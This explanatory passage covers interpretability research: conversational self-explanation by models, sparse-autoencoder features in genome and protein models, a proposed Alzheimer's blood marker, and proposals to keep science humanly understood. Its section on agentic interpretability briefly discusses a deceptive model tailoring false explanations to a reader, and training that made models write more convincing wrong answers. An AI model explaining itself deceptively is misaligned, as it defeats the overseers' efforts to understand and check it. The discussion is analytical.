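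The experiment partly answers Filan. Researchers took a system that plays better than any human, found candidate ideas inside it, and gave four leading players material they seem to have learned from. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and the setting was favourable because chess programs can check every move and grandmasters can learn from examples without explanation. A biologist given twelve unlabelled examples of a protein feature would probably need much more help.

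### When the model explains itself

Been Kim, a co-author of the chess experiment, has since proposed letting the model provide that help. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach **agentic interpretability**. A language model actively tries to help a person understand it through conversation, keeping track of what the person knows and finds confusing and adapting its explanations. In "inspective" interpretability, by contrast, researchers open a model and examine it, as Olah's team did.

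Researchers have imagined a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce one new concept just beyond the player's ability, give it a name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles for it, and answer questions. The name matters because it is hard to discuss a concept that human languages have no word for. Hewitt and others have worked on adding new words to a model's vocabulary for this purpose.

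Such a tutor would address some limits of the grandmaster experiment. The players saw a fixed set of lines and could not ask what was wrong with their own move, so Schut and colleagues suggested letting players try out moves against AlphaZero. A tutor could also state the idea shared by several puzzles, which neither the players nor the researchers could do with confidence.

The disadvantage is that the person now depends on the system they are trying to understand. A concept vector can be wrong, but a deceptive model could also use what it has inferred about the reader to make a false explanation more convincing. Even an honest model may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it chose its move. Another chess program can confirm that the move is good, but this does not show that the explanation is accurate. In OpenAI's prover–verifier experiments, training a model to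 write clearer solutions also taught it to write more convincing wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues accept much of this. They say inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, because a conversation can easily miss important behaviour. They argue for agentic interpretability partly because most advanced models in 2025 were cooperative, which gave people a chance to learn from them before that changed. They also suggest combining the two approaches in what they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would alter parts of a model while it explains what is happening, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with changes the researchers could observe for themselves.

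Conversations are also harder to share and evaluate than diagrams or formulas. Two people who ask different questions will receive different explanations, so they may have no shared explanation to criticise. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end. Evaluation is difficult because the person's replies are part of the method, so every conversation is different. Replacing the human learners with language models would show only that one model can teach another. The last phase of the chess experiment suggests a better test, in which researchers give people new problems after the conversation, without the tutor, and compare their results with those of people who studied the same material on their own.

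*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses a similar term for nearly the opposite goal. It develops statistical models that AI agents can easily read, on the grounds that agents now do much of the data analysis people used to do. The interpretability tests used language models as readers, and the paper leaves open how well the results would apply to people. This is close to the automated version of microscope AI that Hubinger mentioned in 2019, in which one AI system extracts what another has learned and no person has to understand it.

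## Reading biological knowledge out of trained models

Researchers now use methods like those in the chess experiment on models of DNA, proteins and blood samples, hoping to find biology that nobody has described. This applies the middle part of the microscope AI proposal to science. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that may each be interpretable.

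### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network's *activations* are the numbers its artificial neurons output, one per neuron. Until recently, most researchers thought that studying neurons one at a time revealed little about what a network had learned. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

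A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these patterns. It takes in the activations *x* and calculates a much longer list *f*, which gives the strength of each feature. Every feature has its own fixed pattern of activations. The autoencoder multiplies each pattern by its feature's strength and adds up the results to get a copy of the original, *x̂*. Training adjusts the patterns, and the rule for calculating the strengths, to make this loss as small as possible:

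loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|).

The squared distance is small when the copy is accurate. The sum in brackets is a penalty that is small when few features are active, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can copy the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), for a penalty of 7*λ*, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5*λ*. The loss is lower with the single feature. If the network represents some concept as (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder has found a concept that neither neuron represents alone. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and set all but the strongest features to zero.

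The autoencoder does not name its features, so a person or a language model has to label them. One way is to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, write a description, and test whether the description predicts which new inputs will activate it. Researchers can also start from a concept they already know. For example, they can compare stretches of DNA that contain a virus with stretches that don't, and pick the feature whose activity differs most between them.

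### Features in a genome model

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, released Evo 2, a model that reads DNA and predicts the next letter. It learned from genomes across all domains of life, without labels showing where the genes are. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes training a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version. That layer has 4,096 activations. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, about 64 of which are active at each letter of DNA.

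Some features were active on the parts of a gene that code for protein, and others on the stretches between those parts or at the boundaries. There were also features for genes that produce certain RNA molecules, and for DNA that codes for the spirals and sheets in folded proteins. One feature was active just after mutations that ruin the rest of a gene, and much less active after milder ones. The features for gene structure also worked on a gene from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. The training data did include the African elephant, a close relative, which made this test easier.

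The researchers matched features to existing annotations of each genome. A common measure of the match is the F1 score, which is high only if a feature covers most of the places with a given annotation and is rarely active elsewhere. A feature that covers 70% of those places and has 70% of its activity there scores 0.7. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in 2026, ran 55 such tests on human DNA. In 42 of them, Evo 2's features matched the annotations better than its raw activations did, and 26 of those features scored above 0.7. Many known concepts therefore have a fairly clean feature, but many others do not.

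Feature 19,746, one of the most discussed, is active on prophages, which are phage genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. It is also active on the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store in CRISPR arrays, and it stayed active when the researchers scrambled those fragments. They concluded that Evo 2 associates the stored fragments with phages and has not just memorised phage sequences. But a scrambled fragment contains no viral DNA, so the feature may be responding to the CRISPR repeats around it, which would make "phage DNA" an approximate label at best.

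In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used Evo 2's activations without the autoencoder scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored 0.11 higher than that classifier. The Evo 2 researchers had chosen the feature because it stood out on average across 100 random genomes, which does not guarantee that it works well in each one.

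### Features in protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids in much the same way. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, ESM-2. They found that the model's individual neurons tended to mix several concepts, while the autoencoders' features were easier to interpret. Thousands of these features corresponded to known kinds of binding site, structural motif or functional domain. They also warned that judging whether a feature is interpretable remains subjective and takes more expertise for proteins than for text or images.

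Researchers cannot easily say how many features match no known concept, because the count depends on how they search. If they start from known concepts, as they mostly did with Evo 2, they don't find unfamiliar features. Goodfire and the Arc Institute described little more than a dozen of the 32,768 features in detail.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that AI agents running GPT-5 wrote a biological description for each of 16,384 features of ESMC, a newer protein model. The largest groups were structural motifs (3,096 features), binding sites for other molecules (2,984) and protein domains (2,254). Eleven named categories cover all but 271 of the features (less than 2%). But a language model asked to describe a feature will nearly always produce a description, and a feature labeled "structural motif" could still represent a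 motif that no database contains, so these figures don't show that biologists already know 98% of what ESMC learned.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In 2026 Goodfire and the company Prima Mente went further and used a model's features to propose a new sign of disease. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA that included such fragments. The data also recorded methylation, the small chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente then built a classifier on Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% success rate for early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which rose to 97% when the company added protein markers.

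Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the companies' analysis of the classifier. Its training data covered 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of them with an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and more than 30 billion DNA fragments. Researchers had already linked the disease to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on those changes.

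Goodfire first trained simple probes on Pleiades's activations and could easily recover both methylation and the length of each fragment. This showed that the information was present, but not that the classifier used it. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how sensitive the diagnosis was to each of its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

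The way cells pack their DNA plausibly explains why length matters. They wind it around protein spools, with 147 letters around each spool, or 167 including the DNA that links it to the next. When a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut between the spools, so the fragment lengths reflect this packing. Goodfire found that Pleiades represented lengths along a smooth U-shaped curve that bent differently near these two values. This geometric evidence is less clear than the rest, because Goodfire in one place describes the curvature at 167 letters as a minimum and in another as a peak.

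### The simpler test

If fragment length carries the signal, a much simpler model should be able to use it. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant types of cell. That gave 2,478 candidate measurements. The researchers repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90% of the samples. They combined these by logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, so a doctor could read the whole model on one page.

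They tested it on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, who differed in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. The score in the table is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient as more likely to have the disease than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measurements used | Score in the separate study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
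| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated types of cell | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, and Goodfire says it generalises better than the markers other researchers reported. With only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap a lot, so this could be luck. The lower end of the interval for fragment length is barely above chance.

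The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire thinks this may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and not common to all diseases in which brain cells die. The classifier could also have failed because the Parkinson's study collected its samples differently.

Sample collection could also have affected the main result. Blood cells that burst in the tube release their own DNA, so differences in how clinics handle blood could change the fragment lengths. Goodfire acknowledges that length may reflect such a confounder instead of the disease. The separate study makes this less likely, but can't rule it out if both studies handled patients' samples differently from healthy people's. Nobody had shown how Alzheimer's would change fragment lengths, or whether the genes near the 11 measurements are involved. Goodfire said that tests in larger groups were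 under way.

On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). "Finding" is too strong until a larger study confirms the result, and the company's own term for the method, "hypothesis triage", is more accurate. Biologists could have tested any of a huge number of signals in blood, and the model's features gave them a reason to test this one early.

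The same page describes a later step towards medical use: a database of interpretable predictions about whether genetic variants cause disease. It covers all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public archive, and Goodfire reports leading accuracy on 839,000 of them. This accuracy shows that the predictions agree with experts' existing conclusions, but it doesn't confirm a new hypothesis by experiment.

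### Why new knowledge is the hardest to see

People label features by comparing them with what they already know. An exon feature is easy to recognise because biologists have annotated millions of exons. If a feature represented a biological mechanism that no one had described, it would match no annotation and would look much like a feature that represents nothing in particular.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* argues that biology is an especially good field for interpretability, because researchers can compare what they find with decades of molecular biology, databases of known pathways, and experiments that switch off genes one by one. Nothing comparable exists for most of what a language model represents. This makes it easier to check that the method works in biology. But the databases contain only what people have already discovered, so only the experiments can help test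 new findings.

The LAMBDA benchmark gives an idea of how much work it takes to check model predictions that match no existing annotation. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed by hand all 305 unannotated regions that at least two genome models had flagged as phage DNA. Only 22 were likely prophages and 92 were possible ones. The other 191 had weak evidence, belonged to other kinds of mobile DNA, or were probably not phages. Even the 22 likely prophages were new examples of a known kind of element, which reviewers could identify by their genes for viral heads and tails. The agents that found the ART enzyme system had a similar advantage, since its repeats looked like CRISPR.

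*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) nonetheless argues that these tools are well suited to discovery. One way to make this practical is to choose features by their effects before trying to label them. The chess researchers kept a concept only if it helped a weaker program play better. Goodfire ranked features by their effect on the diagnosis, which led it to an unexpected signal.

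People already had a name for fragment length and a way to measure it, and cancer researchers had used it for years. Goodfire relied on their work when it chose the seven measures. The link to Alzheimer's was new. If the nine features had tracked a property of DNA that biologists had no word for, Goodfire would have had much more trouble turning them into a simple test.

### Plausible features from untrained networks

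Labels can also be convincing when they reflect little that a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose learned weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies could not predict text.

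A language model described a sample of features from each autoencoder, then tried to use each description to identify which words in a text had activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They failed, as they should, in a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared.

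Heap and colleagues suggest that this happens because text already has a structure that a random network largely preserves. If the word "Tuesday" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, it will leave a recognisable trace in every layer, and the autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature. But features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, however deep the layer, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts.

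Some features match short DNA sequences, such as the sites where proteins attach to switch genes on. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compared 8,192 features with a catalogue of such sites on one human chromosome. A short sequence could leave a trace in an untrained network, just as a word does, so such a match is only weak evidence that the model learned any biology.

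Fragment length raises a similar problem. It is the number of letters in the input, so an untrained network might well encode it too, and probes recovering it from Pleiades is unremarkable. The more informative findings are that the diagnosis depended on length and that a test based on length alone worked in other people.

Lindsey and colleagues compared trained whole genome models with untrained copies. With simple classifiers on top, one trained model scored 0.979 at telling phage DNA from bacterial DNA, and its untrained copy scored 0.418. Training made a large difference, but the untrained copy still did much better than chance.

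*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. The scanner had measured so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and the standard analysis did not correct for this. Autoencoders carry the same risk. If one irrelevant feature in a thousand happened to match a given annotation, about 33 of Evo 2's 32,768 features would match it by chance.

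The usual safeguard is to choose a feature on one set of data and test it on another. The Evo 2 researchers did this for the feature that responds to damaging mutations, selecting it on 100 stretches of DNA and scoring it on 500 others. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to also state alternative explanations for a result and test their own explanation against them. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) calls for similar discipline in genomics.

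### Whether single neurons are interpretable after all

In autumn 2026 several researchers questioned the reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to mix concepts. The most confusing neurons came from an old image classifier. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

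According to Cammarata, in the remaining cases a neuron starts with one job and then takes on related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools explain part of the change, but the percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the idea that most neurons have one main job a working hypothesis.

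Two further studies in November supported it with experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. More impressively, agents could use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words or word fragments.

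In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron pushes the model towards the answer "John", which explains why it is active for two questions that seem unrelated, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, but that most of these represent something related to it.

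Being able to read a model's neurons does not guarantee a short explanation of what it does. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per word to prevent error from rising more than 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A person might understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow how they combine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether interpretability methods would work on the unpublished designs of leading AI companies.

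All these results come from models of text and images. If they also hold for genome and protein models, biologists could study neurons directly, without training an autoencoder that might add errors of its own. Labelling the neurons would be no easier, though. People can recognise that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* because they already have the concept, but they would have no existing concept to help them recognise a neuron that responds to an undescribed feature of DNA.

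### Testing an extracted explanation

An explanation taken from a biological model contains two claims, one about the model and one about nature. A classifier for Alzheimer's disease could rely on fragment length even if the disease has no effect on fragment length. Researchers need different evidence for each step from the first claim to the second.

| Test | What a good result supports | Example |
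|---|---|---|
| The label predicts when the feature is active on new inputs | The label is accurate | Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons |
| An untrained network gives a clearly worse result | The model learned the feature in training | Lindsey and colleagues' phage classifiers |
| Removing the feature changes the output as expected | The model uses the feature | Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons |
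| A simple model based on the explanation works on new data | The signal exists beyond the original data | Goodfire's test on 25 people |
| An experiment changes the supposed cause and produces the predicted effect | The explanation is true of nature | CRISPR, when scientists added and removed viral fragments |

Passing the test in the first row is not enough, since Heap and colleagues' random networks also passed it. People often stop there because a clear label feels like an explanation. The Alzheimer's work is stronger because it reached the fourth row, though with few people. It is weaker on the third row, because Goodfire estimated the influence of the nine features from the effect of small changes. Measuring how much accuracy the classifier loses when the features are removed would be more direct.

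Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. Researchers could divide one person's blood into several tubes, leave them standing for different lengths of time, and see whether the test's score changes. If it does, sample handling could explain at least part of the result. If the score stays the same and the test works in a much larger group, fragment length would be a verified sign of Alzheimer's. Explaining the link would still take laboratory work on how the disease changes the way cells die or pack their DNA.

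## Proposals for keeping humans able to understand science

If fragment length proves to be a reliable sign of Alzheimer's disease, someone will still have to fund research into why. Scientists and mathematicians have proposed rules and incentives to make sure such research gets done. The most detailed proposal is an October 2026 framework by Heidari and Mohseni of Carnegie Mellon University, who also devised the three tests of understanding used above.

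Heidari and Mohseni begin with an imaginary oracle that answers every scientific question correctly but never explains its answers. People would use its vaccines, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But no one could explain why a vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

### A two-part test for handing work to AI

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They make this assumption so that their argument will still hold as models improve. Some existing guidance keeps tasks with humans partly because AI makes mistakes, a reason that will weaken as AI makes fewer of them. The assumption covers only competence, not whether AI systems share human aims.

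They give three reasons for keeping people able to understand science. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets a community notice and correct failures, including failures of the AI it relies on. And a society can choose its own direction only if its members can question the science behind the choices. From these reasons they derive a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding.** Scientists may hand a task to AI only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so.
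- **Human direction.** Accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Public institutions and affected communities set the goals of research, while researchers judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

Under this test, AI can do more in some phases of research than in others. Confirming that a result reproduces adds no understanding, so AI can do most of that work. Understanding forms during interpretation, so researchers keep the final judgement there. AI's role in data collection depends on the method. In a review of published studies, AI can find and screen the papers, because the understanding comes from combining them. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people studied is the method, so using AI would change the research. Students should do the skill-building parts of each phase without AI until they are competent.

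Heidari and Mohseni mostly propose practices that others can check, because nobody can see whether a scientist formed an interpretation before asking a chatbot. A named person would answer for each research question and conclusion, and examiners, reviewers and hiring committees would find out whether that person can defend the work without AI. Papers would also separate "core" references, which their authors have read and understood, from "skimmed" ones.

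They disclose that the wording of the two-part test in their own paper began as a suggestion from Claude, and that Claude identified four of the main objections they answer. By their standard, this is acceptable as long as they can defend the argument themselves.

### Four rules for results that no one can explain

The test cannot stop AI from verifying findings faster than people can understand them, especially when the AI belongs to a company outside the scientific community. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the resulting gap:

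1. **Labelling.** A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. **Dependence.** An argument that relies on an unexplained finding says so.
3. **Building understanding.** Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and universities give credit for it.
4. **Priority.** This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect what society decides to pursue.

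Suppose an AI system proposes a drug for heart failure, and a large trial shows that it cuts the share of patients who die within a year from 12% to 9%. Doctors can start prescribing it even though no one knows how it works, but the researchers who ran the trial have to state in their report that nobody can explain the effect. If another team tries the drug on a related heart condition because it worked for heart failure, that team has to state in its paper that this reasoning rests on an unexplained result. Funders pay laboratories to find out what the drug does in the body. They put it ahead of an unexplained cream for dry skin, because many more people would be harmed if the heart drug failed. Health authorities, not the AI system, decide whether the benefit justifies the price and side effects.

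The first rule is the hardest to apply, because a yes-or-no label does not suit partial understanding. Biologists might discover which protein the drug blocks but not why blocking it helps. Authors can also be wrong about what they understand, as the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth suggest. Heidari and Mohseni argue that others can catch a false claim of understanding but cannot check a report of how someone worked. Others can catch a false claim only if somebody asks the authors to explain the result, so the label needs to come with a test of their understanding.

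### Whether waiting for an explanation costs lives

One objection is that sick people need treatments more than explanations. Doctors used general anaesthesia in the past without fully knowing how it works, and they still prescribe lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules don't delay treatment, because a drug that works in trials can go to patients with its label while researchers look for the mechanism.

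Some invented numbers show why both matter. Suppose 200,000 people a year could take the heart drug. For 190,000 of them, it lowers the risk of death by three percentage points, which saves 5,700 lives. The other 10,000 also take a common medicine that reacts badly with it, and 1,000 of them die as a result. The trial included too few of these people for anyone to notice. On balance, the drug would still save 4,700 lives a year, so doctors should prescribe it. But an explanation that revealed the reaction in advance would save another 1,000 people a year. Doctors might also discover the danger by monitoring patients, but only after some had died.

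Heidari and Mohseni accept that money spent explaining a drug that works is not available for finding the next one. They also accept that in an emergency researchers might have to skip the work of understanding, for example by letting AI run and interpret all the studies, while people still decide what the research is for. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives decide on it democratically, researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for explanation later.

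This answers the objection about treatment, but people can still disagree about budgets. Someone who cares only about saving lives would fund explanations only when they save more lives than new discoveries would. The priority rule often leads to the same choice because it puts dangerous failures first. The two views differ on results such as the Riemann hypothesis, where an explanation may not save any lives.

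### Whether reliability is enough

Scientists already depend on knowledge that they do not have themselves. Ortmann, whom Heidari and Mohseni cite, argued in 2025 that depending on AI raises no new problem, because it requires only that the AI's reliability be established. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had defended a similar view of computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an opaque simulation's results if the process behind it usually gives trustworthy ones, which they can establish by testing it on known cases and looking at its record. Alex John London applied similar reasoning to medical AI in 2019. He argued that insisting on explainable systems over more accurate ones could harm patients, since doctors often lack a sound causal explanation even for treatments that work.

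Heidari and Mohseni reply that colleagues can question a human expert and hold that person to account, whereas no one in the community understands an unexplained AI result. The point about questioning is weaker now that language models can answer questions about their own proofs, but the point about understanding still holds. Heidari and Mohseni also say that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that understanding is a separate aim.

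People can establish an AI system's reliability only for the kinds of cases they have tested. AlphaFold 3's good record on natural proteins, for example, did not show that it would often still place a molecule in a pocket that Masters and colleagues had blocked. They found the problem because they understood enough chemistry to know what should have happened.

Durán, Formanek and London are therefore right about when to use a result. People should be able to use a well-tested diagnostic tool before there is a theory of how it works. Their arguments help less with deciding when a good track record no longer applies, which is where understanding is most useful.

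An AI that was better than people at science, though, might also be better at spotting its own failures. Heidari and Mohseni answer that at least some people have to understand the science until someone can confirm an AI system's reliability and aims independently of AI. They concede that this reason would be weaker if people could verify that AI was aligned with human aims. Their case would then depend mainly on the value of understanding in itself and on society's ability to govern itself.

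### Whether AI could do the understanding

Humans would still need to understand science if AI systems became full members of the scientific community, because science serves human ends, and understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. AI systems might count as members if they can generate, explain and criticise scientific claims, and a result that only they understood would then count as understood. Heidari and Mohseni don't deny that AI systems could become members one day. They say that current systems can't be penalised as members are and have no reputation to lose, though their developers do.

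This reply depends partly on defining the goal of science as human understanding. A critic who thinks science aims at understanding by anyone, human or not, will say that this definition assumes the conclusion. The practical part of the reply is stronger. If only AI systems understood why the heart drug worked, patients and doctors would have no way to judge a warning about it except to trust the systems that issued it.

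Another objection is that science has always lost understanding, as when researchers stopped computing statistics by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that such knowledge usually passed to other people. They also treat understanding as a matter of degree and ask whether a practice moves the community towards it or away from it. This standard is sensible, and it doesn't always count against AI. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, no one could explain all of it, but ten days later Liu had written it out in prose with help from AI.

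### Control without understanding

People have usually gained control over nature by first trying to understand it. Evans and Duede argue in *After science* (*Science*, 2025) that AI is starting to reverse this. They write that control is beginning to outpace understanding, and in some cases seems possible with no understanding at all. They worry that scientists who can get what they want without finding out why it works may lose interest in the questions that lead to new methods and discoveries.

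Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes how economic pressure could make the loss of understanding permanent. Training a scientist takes many years, but the benefits last for decades because scientists go on to teach others. Computer hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, so its owners need to use it heavily straight away. If AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may buy more computing and admit fewer students. The field would produce more results at first but would later lack the experts to correct the machines. People might then need AI to explain the theories AI had produced, with no obvious way to end that dependence. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* adds that these theories might use concepts people don't have and be written in a form meant for other AI systems.

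This is a prediction, and there is little evidence for it. Hao and colleagues found fewer junior scientists in research teams that used AI, but they could not show that AI was the cause. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Ratti also disputes Paul Humphreys's claim that machine learning pushes scientists out of the loop.

Heidari and Mohseni see the main danger of control without understanding as political, because people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. If a health service had to choose between the heart drug and a cheaper one, and every expert it consulted had got their opinion from the same AI system, a public hearing could do little more than repeat the system's answer.

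Heidari and Mohseni suggest that people would still need to make the choice themselves, even with an AI that understood human values perfectly. They compare it to an election. If a computer could predict the winner with certainty, the country would still have to vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. People also form their values partly by arguing about them, so an AI that skipped the argument would miss part of what it was supposed to measure.

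The comparison is good, but it justifies less understanding than the framework requires. Most voters cannot assess the evidence for a vaccine, and democracies manage because some independent experts can. A society can also decide from a trial that a drug costs too much without knowing how the drug works. But it does need enough people who can tell when the official account is wrong in areas where a mistake would matter. This is a strong reason for the priority rule but only a weak one for explaining every theorem.

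### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians began to organise before most of the year's famous proofs appeared. In September 2025, about 60 people from 10 countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the workshop's organisers, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), recall that some participants looked forward to handing over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others thought those parts might hold something essential to the craft. They agreed that mathematicians' own values should determine how the field adopts new technology.

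Sixteen people then spent eight months writing a joint statement, which they published on 2 June 2026. They included Michael Harris and Johannes Schmitt, whose team came first in First Proof's second batch later that month. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that the statement had involved more debate than any other text that short in Ochigame's experience.

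In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) set out what they think mathematicians value. A proof should give understanding as well as certainty, and reading it should not in principle require proprietary knowledge or equipment. Named authors should take credit and responsibility, and mathematicians should choose their own questions. They warn that AI threatens each of these values. For example, mathematicians may start to favour problems because a machine can solve them, and the field may permanently lose some of its broader understanding.

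Under its 23 recommendations, mathematicians should disclose their tools, trace the sources of ideas that AI has reused, and take full responsibility for correctness. Professional societies should also insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues, and might require a human description of the central argument in any result obtained with automated tools. Governments should pay for public computing, and universities should have laboratories independent of industry.

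The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people had signed it by one count in June. The union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman praised the declaration's statement of mathematicians' values but objected that its recommendations did more to protect their culture.

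The emphasis on peer review partly supports this criticism, since volunteers certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, without a journal and more thoroughly than referees usually check proofs. The suggestion about human descriptions is harder to dismiss as custom, because following it would have shown exactly what was missing from that proof on the day it came out.

### Mathematicians respond to the companies

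More groups formed after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. Weinreich reports that more than 100 mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics the next day, and that it had about 700 members by late September. On 11 September, a group of Fields Medallists issued a statement describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, which about 8,000 people endorsed. On 21 September, nine leading mathematicians set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence to advise the companies.

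The advisory group asked mathematicians what would make a release responsible and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It also restates the norm that authors should understand their own argument, check it themselves, and explain it to colleagues in seminars. A week later, OpenAI published its 722 papers, which came from an unreleased model.

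The group has no power over the companies. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their own rules have the same weakness, but they think the rules still provide a standard for judging what companies do. A company meets the standard if it publishes results openly with machine-checkable proofs and pays for people to study them, and falls short if it releases results faster than anyone can examine them. OpenAI's October release met the standard in some respects and fell short in others.

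### Giving credit for explanation

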